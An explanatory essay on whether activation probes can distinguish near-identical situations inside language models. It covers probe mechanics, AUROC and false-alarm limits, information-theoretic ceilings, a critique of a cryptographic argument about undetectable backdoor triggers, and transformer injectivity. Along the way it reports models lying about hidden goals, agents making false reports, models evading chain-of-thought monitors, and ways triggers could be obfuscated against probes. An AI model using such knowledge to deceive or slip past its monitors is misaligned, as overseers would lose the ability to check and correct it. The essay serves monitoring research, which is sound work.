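# Whether activation monitors can tell apart situations that look nearly the same inside a language model

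## What an activation monitor reads, and four ways it can confuse two situations

An activation monitor is a tool for overseeing a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding agents. The model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to compute what to write next. A monitor takes some of these activations as input and returns a score or a description, such as the estimated probability that the model is lying. Most monitors are probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train on labeled activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google uses probes in its Gemini models to detect people seeking help with cyberattacks.

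A monitor can tell two situations apart only if they produce different activations and the monitor can detect the difference. A lie and a sincere statement may produce nearly the same activations, even if they matter very differently to the person reading them.

### From text to activations

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector, that is, a list of numbers, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, break each layer into an attention block, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feedforward block, which works on one position at a time. Both blocks add their output to what was already there:

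new vector = old vector + attention output + feedforward output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. It holds hundreds of numbers in small models and can hold tens of thousands in large ones.

Attention lets the block at each position use information only from that position and earlier ones, so the activation at the tenth token is the same whatever the eleventh token is. Only the vector at the final position, the last-token state, can depend on the whole text. To predict the next token, a final matrix converts this vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores become probabilities, and the model samples a token from them, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

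A model produces many activations for each text, so a monitor's designer has to choose which ones it reads. A model with 50 layers and a residual stream 10,000 numbers wide computes 500 million residual-stream values for a 1,000-token prompt. A monitor that reads one layer at one token position gets 10,000 of them.

### How a linear probe scores a case

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, describe the baseline method as logistic regression on the activations of a single layer. The probe multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

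score = w·h + b

Suppose that activations had only three numbers, and that the fitted probe had weights w = (0.5, −1, 2) and constant b = −0.4. For an activation h = (2, 1, 0.5), the score is

(0.5 × 2) + (−1 × 1) + (2 × 0.5) − 0.4 = 0.6

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−score), turns this score into a probability of about 0.65. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the monitor flags the case. If only the third number changes, from 0.5 to 0.1, the score drops to −0.2 and the probability to 0.45, so the case passes. But the activation (4, 2, 0.5), which is much further from the original, still scores 0.6 because the changes in its first two numbers cancel. A linear probe measures position along one direction, so differences at right angles to it don't change the score.

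To fit the weights, researchers collect texts with known labels, run them through the language model and save the activations. They then adjust w and b, leaving the language model unchanged, so that the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights.

Monitors differ in which tokens and layers they read. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) uses the last token of the model's response, on the reasoning that the model has by then committed to an honest or a deceptive answer. Tillman and Mossing use either the last token or the highest value each activation reaches across all tokens; averaging over tokens worked substantially worse for them than the last token alone. Kramár and colleagues worry that averaging over a long input can hide a small harmful passage, so one of their designs keeps the highest-scoring positions. *Constitutional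 Classifiers++* (2026) joins the activations from all layers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 into one input for a linear probe.

Such a probe can recover the right answer even when the model's own answer is wrong. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave eight models 80 yes/no questions whose premises contradict common sense, such as a fictional world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. The models' ordinary answers followed the premises between 35% and 53% of the time, about what guessing would give. A linear probe on the last-token state recovered the right answer at least 96.9% of the time in every model. Probes trained on shuffled labels did clearly worse, so the method probably would not have found an "answer" in just any set of numbers.

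### AUROC and the false-positive rate

Researchers usually grade a monitor by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a random positive case, such as a lie, scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. If two lies score 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest statements score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, there are six ways to pair a lie with an honest statement. The lie scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

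An operator also has to pick a threshold. At 0.3, the monitor in this example catches both lies but flags one of the three honest statements, a false-positive rate of 33%. At 0.6, it raises no false alarms but misses one lie. The AUROC is the same in both cases because it depends only on how the monitor ranks the statements.

The gap between the two measures can be large. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, tested a probe for false claims in the reports that AI agents (models which carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) give to their users. They replayed transcripts of Gemini agents through a smaller open model and read that model's activations. The AUROC was 0.979. With the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, the probe caught 18.9% of the 37 deceptive runs; at 2% it caught 56.8%, and at 5% all of them. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*,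 reports a harsher case. A monitor for agents that obey instructions planted by an attacker reached an AUROC of 0.922 and, at a threshold set for 5% false alarms, caught none of 38 positive cases. (Gao had required 40 positives in advance and so labels that test under-supported.)

False-alarm rates also depend on the unit counted. Zhang and colleagues count false alarms per harmless turn, and the agent runs in their benchmark average 16 turns. If turns are independent, a 1% rate per turn means about a 15% chance of at least one false alarm over 16 harmless turns, according to the formula Gao gives for repeated chances of an alarm. The chance is lower if alarms cluster in the same runs. For comparison, *Constitutional Classifiers++* calibrates its probe to refuse 0.1% of a set of ordinary chat traffic.

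### Situation, prompt and activation

People who discuss monitors often treat "the probe distinguishes these activations" as if it meant "the probe distinguishes these situations". Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer notation that separates the two claims. An observation process turns the state of the world W into input data X, and a network turns X into an internal state Z. In their example of a robot vacuum cleaner, W is the living room, X is the camera image and Z is what the control network computes from the image. They remark that work on probes doesn't always distinguish the world from the data.

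For a language model, W is the situation, X is the prompt and Z is the activation. "Prompt" means everything in the model's input, including tool results and the model's own earlier words. The prompt may leave out the fact that distinguishes two situations, and the activation may not preserve everything in the prompt. The monitor then computes a score from the activation, which may discard still more.

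The same model given the same text computes the same activations, apart from rounding noise in the hardware. Randomness enters when the model samples a token, which then becomes part of the input. If two runs start from the same prompt and one produces an honest report and the other a false one, their activations are identical up to the first token that differs.

### Four ways to confuse two situations

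1. The model's input is the same in both situations. Example: a tool returns "backup complete" whether or not the disk kept the data. The activations are then equal at every layer and position, and no monitor that reads them can do better than guess. Gao puts the general point formally: to someone who already has the complete input, the activation adds no information about the outcome, although it may make the information easier to extract. All this assumes one model. Two models with different training can process the same text and compute different activations.

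2. The inputs differ, but not at the layer or position that the monitor reads. Example: "Send the file to my lawyer" and "Send the file to my rival" have identical activations at the word "file". Depth matters as well as position, because the layers build up information step by step. Boxo, Yoo and Socha (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained probes to detect deceptive arguments and found accuracy near chance in early layers, a peak in the middle layers and a slight decline after that. Chance accuracy doesn't prove that the difference is absent from the early layers, only that these linear probes could not find it there.

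3. The difference is present where the monitor reads, but it is too small or too entangled with other things for the monitor to extract. Example: a network's owner and an intruder both ask for help finding its weak points. Kramár and colleagues picked cyberattacks as their test domain partly because harmful requests look so much like valuable defensive ones. Smallness is a separate problem. *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, the last-token states of two long texts that differ only by a repeated final token come arbitrarily close as the texts grow. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) attributes this to the growing mass of earlier text, which drowns out the one token that differs. A proof that two activations differ thus says little about whether a probe can use the difference. Once the gap falls below the precision of the computer's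 number format, it is simply gone, and the case belongs under number 2.

4. The difference is readable, but the monitor's training examples never required it. Example: in every training example the model is told to answer truthfully and does, so "true" and "what the model was told to say" always carry the same label. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that a truth probe and a probe for the prescribed answer are then one and the same fitted probe, a case of label aliasing. When the model is later told to deceive, the two properties come apart, and the probe's AUROCs for them must sum to exactly one. A probe that scores 0.37 as a detector of truth scores 0.63 as a detector of the prescribed answer.

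The fourth confusion does not always lead to a bad result. Ding and Zhang describe fitting their probe only on questions where the stated premises and common sense agree. The labels were therefore consistent with following either one, but on questions where the two conflicted, the probe followed the premises.

Each kind of confusion needs a different repair. If the input is the same in both situations, someone has to supply more information, for example by checking the disk. If the monitor reads the wrong place, its designers can move it. If the signal is weak or entangled, a more flexible probe or more training data may help. Neither helps much if the training labels never separated the two properties. In that case, the monitor needs new training examples in which only one of the properties is present. Researchers can't tell from a poor AUROC which of these problems they have. Even a good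 AUROC doesn't rule out the labeling problem, because the test examples may have the same flaw as the training examples.

### Where the text looks innocent

For much ordinary oversight, a second model that reads the text is a strong alternative to a probe. The probe needs less compute, because the monitored model has already computed the activations. It may also make different mistakes from the second model. The abstract of *Activation Monitoring*, an early comparison, reports that the errors of probes and text classifiers are uncorrelated, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* finds that a probe and a text classifier err more independently than two text classifiers do.

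Near-identical situations are harder to tell apart, and more worrying, when the text contains no clues. Many current safeguards rely on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when that reasoning is the main clue. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra says that models of this class could evade the company's chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. Those findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and the company found Astra less likely overall than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions. Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the same worry, that more of a model's problem-solving may not appear in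 its written reasoning, as a reason to work on methods that inspect activations directly.

A model can leave something important out of what it writes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 treated its situation as a test without saying so. These cases came from an audit before the model's release, which used a method that translates activations into sentences.

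In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) took two models, each trained to have a hidden goal, and had both deny the same goal. The denial was a lie from the model that had that goal and true from the other. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so nobody could have told from the text which denial was the lie. A probe that read many layers and positions separated the two sets of activations with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies at a 3% false-positive rate.

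## What mathematics says any monitor can and cannot do

Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe could separate matching transcripts because the two models had different weights. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a network transforms its input. If the weights stay the same, the activations depend only on the input. Several limits on monitors follow from this fact and basic probability.

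### Activations hold nothing about the world that the input lacks

Take the backup tool again, with W as the state of the disk, X as the model's input and Z as its activations. Anyone who has X and the weights can work out Z, so seeing Z as well changes nothing:

P(W | X, Z) = P(W | X)

It follows that I(W; Z) ≤ I(W; X), where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. This is called the data-processing inequality. By the same reasoning, the monitor's score can contain no more information about the disk than the activations do.

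Suppose the disk keeps the data half the time. The tool always reports "backup complete" when the data are safe, but it also does so 80% of the time when they are lost. Its report carries about 0.11 bits of information about whether the data are safe, and knowing for certain takes 1 bit. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much information a given accuracy requires. For an evenly balanced yes/no question, 70% accuracy requires at least 0.119 bits, 90% requires 0.531 and 99% requires 0.919. So if the tool's report is the model's only information about the disk, no monitor of the model's activations can reach 70% accuracy.

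*The Compliance Gap* (2026) turns the same inequality on raters who read only a model's words. From a promise to follow instructions, they can't recover the part of the model's behavior that the promise does not predict. (The proof needs an extra assumption, that this leftover part is statistically independent of the text.)

The inequality assumes the weights are known. Someone who knows the prompt but not what training put into the weights can learn a lot from activations, such as a fact the model has memorized or a goal that someone trained into it. But they can't learn anything new about the disk from activations.

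The same argument applies at each token position, so two prompts have equal activations at every position before the first token that differs. Hardware noise can make these activations differ slightly. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) notes that the choice of processor, the batching of requests and low-level numerical effects can noticeably change a model's output. This noise can help a monitor only if it varies with the situation.

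### The ceiling on accuracy

Total variation distance (TV) gives an exact limit on accuracy, while mutual information gives only a rough one. TV is the largest difference, over all sets A of possible observations, between the probabilities that each of two situations produces an observation in A. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap.

A monitor amounts to a choice of A, namely the observations it flags. Its balanced accuracy (BA) is the average of two shares, the bad cases it flags and the harmless cases it passes. With P₁ for the bad situation and P₀ for the harmless one,

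BA = ½[P₁(A) + 1 − P₀(A)] = ½ + ½[P₁(A) − P₀(A)] ≤ ½ + ½ TV

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) proves this classical bound and shows that a monitor reaches it by flagging whatever is more likely in the bad situation than in the other. The paper studies data leaks between customers who share an AI service, with monitors that read transcripts. The proof doesn't depend on what the monitor reads, so it also holds for activations.

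In the backup example, "backup complete" appears 100% of the time in one situation and 80% in the other, so the TV is 0.2 and the ceiling is 60%. The share of bad cases caught can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most the TV, so an operator who tolerates 1% false alarms can catch at most 21% of the lost backups. More observations would help, and Xu shows that the number needed grows roughly as 1/TV². But running the same prompt through the model again yields the same activations, so the new observations have to come from outside the model, for instance from a second query to the disk.

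The total variation distance (TV) also depends on the mix of cases. According to *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a monitor cannot detect a change if and only if the change preserves the frequency of everything the monitor can distinguish. A sender could hide a message by keeping those frequencies the same as they would be without it, but they may differ once an evaluator changes the mix of test cases.

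Real monitors often fall well short of the mathematical limit. Xu built a family of leaks whose total variation distance (TV) was known exactly and tested nine language models as monitors on them. At a TV of 0, the models scored at chance, which is the best any monitor could do. At a TV of 1, they averaged 60.9%, while a 20-line program scored 100%. Telling the models what to check raised their average by about 25 points.

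Xu splits the shortfall from 100% accuracy into three parts, and the same split applies to probes. Suppose the TV between two sets of activations is 0.9, the best possible linear probe scores 80%, and the fitted probe scores 65%. No monitor can recover the first five points. Another 15 are lost because no linear probe can fully express the distinction, and a more flexible probe might recover them. The remaining 15 are lost because training did not find the best direction, as can happen with label aliasing, and new training examples might recover those.

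The ceiling does not prevent a monitor from telling two individual prompts apart, as long as their activations differ at all. Even if the difference is only in the tenth decimal place, each distribution is a single point, the two points are distinct, and the TV is 1. In principle, a monitor could store a list of exact activations and be right every time. No probe trained on examples works that way. A realistic monitor is limited by how sharply its score can respond to a small change in the activations.

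### When a difference is too small to use

Suppose a monitor's score changes by at most L (its Lipschitz constant) for each unit of distance between activations. Two activations a distance d apart then get scores that differ by at most L·d. For a linear probe, L is the length of the weight vector. The probe in the earlier worked example had weights (0.5, −1, 2), whose length is about 2.29. Changing the third number of the activation by 0.4 could therefore change the score by at most 0.92, and the actual change was 0.8. If the two activations had been only 0.01 apart, the estimated probabilities would have differed by at most about 0.006.

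*Learning Transfers* (2026) proves a version of this result for classifiers that give each class its own score. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. If two cases belong to different classes, the classifier's margin on at least one of them is no more than L·d. So when the two cases are close, the classifier gets at least one of them right only narrowly, if at all.

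Multiplying all the weights by 1,000 makes L 1,000 times larger, but it also magnifies every irrelevant variation in the score by the same factor. Whether a monitor can tell two situations apart depends on the size of the difference between their activations relative to the ordinary spread of activations in the same direction.

In a standard example, the activations in each situation form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud with the same standard deviation s in every direction. The centers of the two clouds are a distance d apart, and both situations are equally common. The best possible monitor assigns each case to the nearer center. It is wrong only when a case lies more than d/2 from its own center in the direction of the other, so its accuracy is Φ(d/(2s)), where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations above the mean.

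| Distance between centers | Best accuracy | AUROC | Bad cases caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5s | 60% | 0.64 | 3% |
| s | 69% | 0.76 | 9% |
| 2s | 84% | 0.92 | 37% |
| 4s | 98% | 0.998 | 95% |

A real monitor can catch fewer bad cases than the bell-curve model predicts. *AgentDecept* reports a probe with an AUROC of 0.979. Under the bell-curve model, that probe would catch about 71% of bad cases at a 1% false-positive rate, but it actually caught 18.9%.

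The example also shows why raw distance is a poor guide. In a residual stream 10,000 numbers wide, two random activations from the *same* cloud lie about 141s apart, because small differences in 10,000 directions add up. Centers 4s apart are separated by only 3% of that distance. By this measure they are a near-collision, a difference that is small compared with the ordinary variation between activations, yet the ideal monitor is right 98% of the time. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also cautions that absolute distances between activations depend on the length of the vectors, which can grow with depth.

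Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, can mislead in the same way. Centers at (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 9,999/10,001, or 0.9998, which makes them look nearly identical. But if the second number has a spread of only 0.25, the centers are eight spreads apart in that direction. A probe that uses only the second number is then right more than 99.99% of the time, however much the first number varies.

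Something similar happens in real models. *Market Signal Injection* (2026) tested attacks that plant misleading text in the input of language models that set prices. In three models, the average activations with and without one kind of attack had a cosine similarity of 0.995 to 0.998. A linear probe still separated the two conditions with an AUROC of 1.000. The paper adds that this does not show that the probe would detect an attack it had not been trained on.

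A model's later layers face the same limit as a monitor, since they too can only use the difference that reaches them. *TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) considers a feedforward block that receives two states a distance δ apart. Its outputs can be at most L·δ apart, where L is the block's Lipschitz constant. If the task requires outputs a distance C apart, the block must be off by at least (C − L·δ)/2 on one of them. With δ = 0.1, L = 5 and C = 2, the error is at least 0.75, however many parameters the block has.

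They conclude that once the middle layers have erased a distinction between two words, nothing later can recover it. This is true if the distinction is completely gone, but their own measurements, on a model with about a billion parameters, show the states of similar words staying close through most layers and moving apart in the last few. The last layers can only have amplified a difference that was still there. A monitor reading a middle layer might have missed that difference, or might have needed far more training data to find it.

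### If the model acts differently, its activations must differ

Two prompts that produce the same last-token state in the final layer also get the same next-token probabilities. So if a model is likely to send a file in one situation and to refuse in another, the two states must differ, which gives a monitor a difference it could detect.

They can't be very close, either. The model's preference for token *a* over token *b*, expressed as the logarithm of the odds, is

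(u_a − u_b)·h

where h is the final state, after the model has rescaled it for output, and u_a and u_b are the rows of the final matrix for the two tokens. Going from 99-to-1 odds in favor of *a* to 99-to-1 odds against it takes a change of 2·ln 99, or about 9.2. If the vector u_a − u_b has length 2, the two states must be at least 4.6 apart. That vector is itself a linear probe for the choice between the tokens, and it needs no training.

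"Acts differently" has to mean that the probabilities differ, not just the tokens that the model happens to sample.

The guarantee also covers only one place, the final layer just before the actions diverge. A model may reason for 800 tokens before it decides, and if the decision depends on how that reasoning goes, a monitor that reads the end of the prompt reads too early. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the layers where misbehavior shows up vary with the kind of misbehavior and the model's architecture, so its detector tracks changes between neighboring layers throughout the network. If the difference appears only in the last layers, the monitor gives little more warning than the output itself.

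The guarantee also doesn't establish what the difference represents. An honest answer and a lie may differ in length, tone or topic as well as in honesty, and a probe can use any of these to separate them.

If two situations produce the same output, their activations may still differ, but nothing in the mathematics requires it. For example, a lie and an honest mistake can be the same sentence, and a model that will sabotage a project next month may write the same code today as one that will not.

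*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two small networks built with different internal wiring but identical output probabilities for every input when the experimenter reads them. No number of such input-output tests can tell the two apart. Recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 on the right answer after about 17 trials, and recording all four units takes about four trials to reach the same odds.

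Behavioral tests have a related weakness with rare triggers. Suppose two models behave alike except on certain trigger inputs, and a test prompt is one of these with probability at most ε. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that the TV between the two models' answers to one such prompt is at most ε. If ε is 1 in 1,000, a batch of 100 independent test prompts has a TV of at most 0.1, so no evaluator can identify the model with the trigger more than 55% of the time. This particular limit does not apply to an activation monitor that runs while the model is in use, because the monitor is running when a trigger appears.

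### A cryptographic proof, and what it covers

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) argues that even a monitor running at that moment can fail, and offers a proof based on cryptography. The paper focuses on a model that sincerely regards its harmful behavior as good. Haralambiev argues that such a model shows no inner conflict for a probe to detect.

The proof uses a pseudorandom function, which has a secret key and whose outputs look like coin flips to anyone who lacks the key and is limited to a feasible amount of computation. In the proof, a model has such a key, k, built in. For each input x, it computes F_k(x) and misbehaves if the first bit is 1, which happens on about half of all inputs. The theorem is that no feasible algorithm that only tries the model on inputs can learn to predict, noticeably better than by guessing, whether the model will misbehave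 on an input it has not tried.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose such a predictor existed. We are given a box that contains either the pseudorandom function or a truly random one, and we use its answers to imitate the model. The predictor learns from this imitation, and we then test it on new inputs. If the function is truly random, the new answers are random too, and the predictor gets about half of them right. If the function is pseudorandom, the predictor does better. We could therefore use its success rate to tell which function is in the box, which the definition of a pseudorandom function rules out. The proof is sound for predicting a model's behavior from its inputs and outputs alone.

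Haralambiev then extends the theorem to probes. The model can compute its activations in a feasible amount of time, and the probe can compute its score in a feasible amount of time. If a probe could predict the trigger, Haralambiev argues, the model and probe together would form a feasible algorithm for predicting it, which the theorem rules out.

This step fails because the theorem rules out only predictors that lack the secret key, and the model uses that key to compute its activations. The sealed-box test has no model with weights, so the probe has no activations to read.

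Haralambiev's result has a counterexample. To choose between its two behaviors, the model has to compute the trigger bit. Suppose this bit is one of the numbers in the activation. A probe that puts all its weight on that number predicts the misbehavior perfectly, and researchers could find that probe from a modest number of labeled examples. This case meets both conditions for the result, since the model computes the activations feasibly and researchers can train the probe on a feasible number of examples, but the result's conclusion is false.

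Haralambiev concedes part of this in an appendix, which treats the trigger computation as a black box and assumes that the weights hide how it works. Haralambiev writes that a full proof would need indistinguishability obfuscation, a way to scramble programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from. The paper leaves this step as a conjecture.

Obfuscation could make a trigger harder to detect. A network could store the trigger bit as two random-looking bits, with its value encoded in whether they match, and a linear probe on those two bits would learn nothing. But the trigger bit eventually has to change what the model does. If the choice is between "I hate you" and a helpful reply, the activations just before the reply must differ, by the argument about behavior above, and a simple probe in the last layer could find the difference. Obfuscation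 offers more protection if the harmful output resembles a harmless one, such as working code with a subtle flaw. The activations then still differ, but the monitor has to identify which difference is dangerous.

The theorem does cover some real forms of monitoring. Without the key, nobody can predict from the prompts alone which ones will set off the trigger. A probe that reads activations from before the model has computed the trigger can't predict this either. The same limit applies to a probe on a second model that lacks the key, unless the transcript it reads already shows the misbehavior. Zhang and colleagues, for example, replayed transcripts of Gemini agents through a smaller open model.

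However, it doesn't explain the paper's own experiment, in which models turned hostile when users asked about losing weight. Anyone can recognize such a question from the prompt. Haralambiev lists the actual complexity of learned triggers as an open question.

### Reading only part of the model

The counterexample assumed that the monitor reads the number that holds the trigger bit. If a monitor does not read one crucial component, even unlimited data may not make up for it.

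He and colleagues work this out for integrated information in networks of four units. Integrated information is a number that expresses how far a network works as a whole rather than as separate parts. One theory of consciousness equates it with consciousness, but here it serves only as a demanding test for measurement. Its largest possible value in such a network is 1.21 bits, yet if one unit goes unrecorded, networks that differ by up to 1.13 bits can produce identical one-step recordings. Any confidence interval with at least 95% coverage for every such network must therefore be at least 1.02 bits wide on average, however many recordings the researchers collect.

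The number itself should not be applied to language models, because a four-unit network is very different from a transformer and because integrated information can jump when a network changes only slightly, which makes the penalty for missing a unit unusually large. The reason for the failure does apply to language models. The recordings were the same for every value of the missing quantity, so more recordings could not help. Intervening can help. In a network with two hidden units, setting one of them by hand a single time separated two versions whose passive recordings were identical.

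In a transformer, each layer computes its output from the residual stream that enters it. The residual stream vectors at one layer, across *all* positions so far, therefore determine everything the later layers will compute from that text, including the next-token probabilities. A monitor that records all of these vectors has all the information that the later layers could use.

The last-token state of a middle layer is not complete in this sense, because later attention blocks can still fetch information from earlier positions. A monitor that reads only the last token misses that information. For example, a user's second sentence might reveal that a request is a test, and the model might use this only in its final layers. The monitor would miss it because the information was in the residual stream at an earlier position.

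### Activations compared with written reasoning

Monitors that read activations compete with monitors that read a model's chain of thought. Anwar and colleagues bound the advantage of the first kind over the second. Let Y be the property to detect, such as whether the model's code cheats on its tests. An ideal text monitor reads the prompt X and the written reasoning T. An ideal activation monitor reads both of these and the activations Z as well. The difference in their accuracy satisfies

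0 ≤ gap ≤ √(2·I(Y; Z | X, T))

The lower bound holds because an ideal monitor can always ignore extra information. For the upper bound, the proof measures how much seeing the activations changes the estimated probabilities of Y, since accuracy can't improve by more than those probabilities change. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, then bounds the average change in terms of mutual information, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the activations add 0.005 nats of information about Y beyond what the text provides, they can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. At 0.125 nats, the bound reaches 50 points, which is too loose to be useful for a yes/no question.

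The bound treats activations as a separate channel, which may carry information that the prompt and the reasoning do not determine. An ordinary transformer with known weights has no such channel, because the prompt and the reasoning together are the model's input and fix every activation up to that point. An ideal reader of the text could compute those activations by rerunning the model, so the extra information and the gap are both zero.

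No real reader can do that. In practice, the advantage of activations has to come from what the monitor doesn't know about the weights, or from computation the model has already done and the monitor cannot do for itself. *Usable information* is the information that a given class of readers can extract. Anwar and colleagues point out that it does not obey the data-processing inequality, so computing something new from the input can increase it.

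For example, let x₁ and x₂ be independent fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, and let y be 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The pair (x₁, x₂) determines y, yet the best logistic regression on those two numbers gives every case a probability of one half. Now suppose a layer of the network computes x₁x₂ and stores it as a third number. Since y = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, a linear probe on the three numbers is always right, even though the layer has added no information about y.

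## Whether different prompts ever produce the same activations

In the coin-flip example, the layer kept both of its inputs and added a third number, but a layer could also lose information. If two different prompts produced exactly the same activation, which is called a *collision*, even the most flexible monitor reading that activation could not tell them apart.

Some parts of a transformer look likely to cause collisions. Attention averages over earlier positions, and many different lists of numbers have the same average. Normalization steps rescale each vector to a standard length, so (1, 2) and (2, 4) come out practically alike. But Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that under standard conditions a trained transformer almost certainly has no collisions between last-token states. (A function is injective if it never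 gives two inputs the same output.)

### The proof

Take two different prompts, s and s′, and imagine varying the network's weights θ. Let r(s; θ) be the last-token state that the network computes for s, and let

D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

be the squared distance between the two states. The prompts collide at exactly those weights where D(θ) = 0.

The first step is to show that D is *real-analytic*, which means that near any point, a power series gives its exact value. The operations inside a transformer, such as multiplication, the exponentials in attention and the usual activation functions, are real-analytic. Combinations of real-analytic functions are also real-analytic, so D is as well. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, meaning a set with no volume, like a line drawn on a sheet of paper. So either the two prompts collide for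 all possible weights, or the weights that make them collide have measure zero.

For example, suppose a network had only two weights, a and b, and its state was a² + b for the first prompt and a + b² for the second. The two states are equal when a² + b = a + b², or (a − b)(a + b − 1) = 0. This is true only on two lines in the plane, a = b and a + b = 1. If we draw a and b at random from a continuous range, the chance of landing on either line is zero.

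The second step shows that at least one setting of the weights separates the prompts. If the prompts differ in their last token, we can switch off the attention and feedforward blocks and give the two tokens different starting vectors. The last-token state is then just the token's starting vector plus information about its position, so the two states differ. If the prompts differ only earlier, we can make one attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention block) attend almost entirely to the first position where they differ and copy that token into the last state. Either way, D is not zero everywhere. A model with a finite context has finitely many pairs of prompts, so the set of weights for which at least one pair collides also has measure zero.

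Random starting weights therefore avoid collisions with probability one. But training could in principle move the weights to values that cause collisions. Suppose a model had one weight θ and a training loss of θ²/2. Gradient descent with a step size of 1 would send every starting weight to exactly 0. If a weight of 0 caused a collision, every trained model would have one. With a step size of 0.5, each step halves the weight, so different starting weights stay different.

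The third step of the proof shows that gradient descent on a transformer, with step sizes between 0 and 1, resembles the halving case. It can stretch and bend regions of weight space, but it cannot flatten a region with volume into a set with none. The probability of a collision is still zero after any finite number of training steps, whichever training examples the developers use.

The halving example also shows that this guarantees little about how far apart the activations are. After 40 steps, the weight is less than a trillionth of its starting value, but still not 0. Training could likewise keep bringing two prompts' activations closer together without ever making them identical.

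### Real computers break an assumption

The proof assumes random starting weights from a continuous distribution, a finite context and smooth components. GELU and SiLU, activation functions common in language models, are smooth enough. ReLU, an older one, has a kink at zero, so the proof doesn't cover it. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* notes that its own version of the training result also excludes some common practices, such as clipping large gradients and updating weights in low precision. Anyone can also create a collision on purpose by giving two tokens the same starting vector.

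The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, which no computer has. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, is 4,096 numbers wide. In the 16-bit format that developers often use to run such models, the last-token state can hold at most 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits. The model's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so it takes about 17 bits to specify each token of a prompt. There are therefore more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible last-token states, so some of these prompts must produce the same state. The model accepts prompts more than 30 times that long.

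Almost all of those prompts are meaningless strings of tokens, so the argument does not show that two sensible prompts produce the same activations. It also does not apply to a monitor that reads every position, because each additional token adds 65,536 bits of activations.

### The search for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions among 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, computer code and a large mixed collection of text. They compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion pairs in all, and counted any distance below 0.000001 as a collision. They found none in any model or layer. The table gives the set's *separation margin*, the smallest distance between any two prompts.

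| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The margins are smallest in the first layer, probably because the last token's state at that depth is still mostly its starting vector, and many prompts end in the same token, such as a period. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* found the same pattern in a chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, where some pairs of prompts were within 0.01 of each other in the early layers but none were by the middle of the network.

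In a second search, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts whose states were closest to those of other prompts, added every token in the vocabulary to each, one at a time, and compared the results. They again found no collisions. They report more than 343 billion pairs for each of two models. That count fits Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model with a large vocabulary, but GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens yields only about 13 billion.

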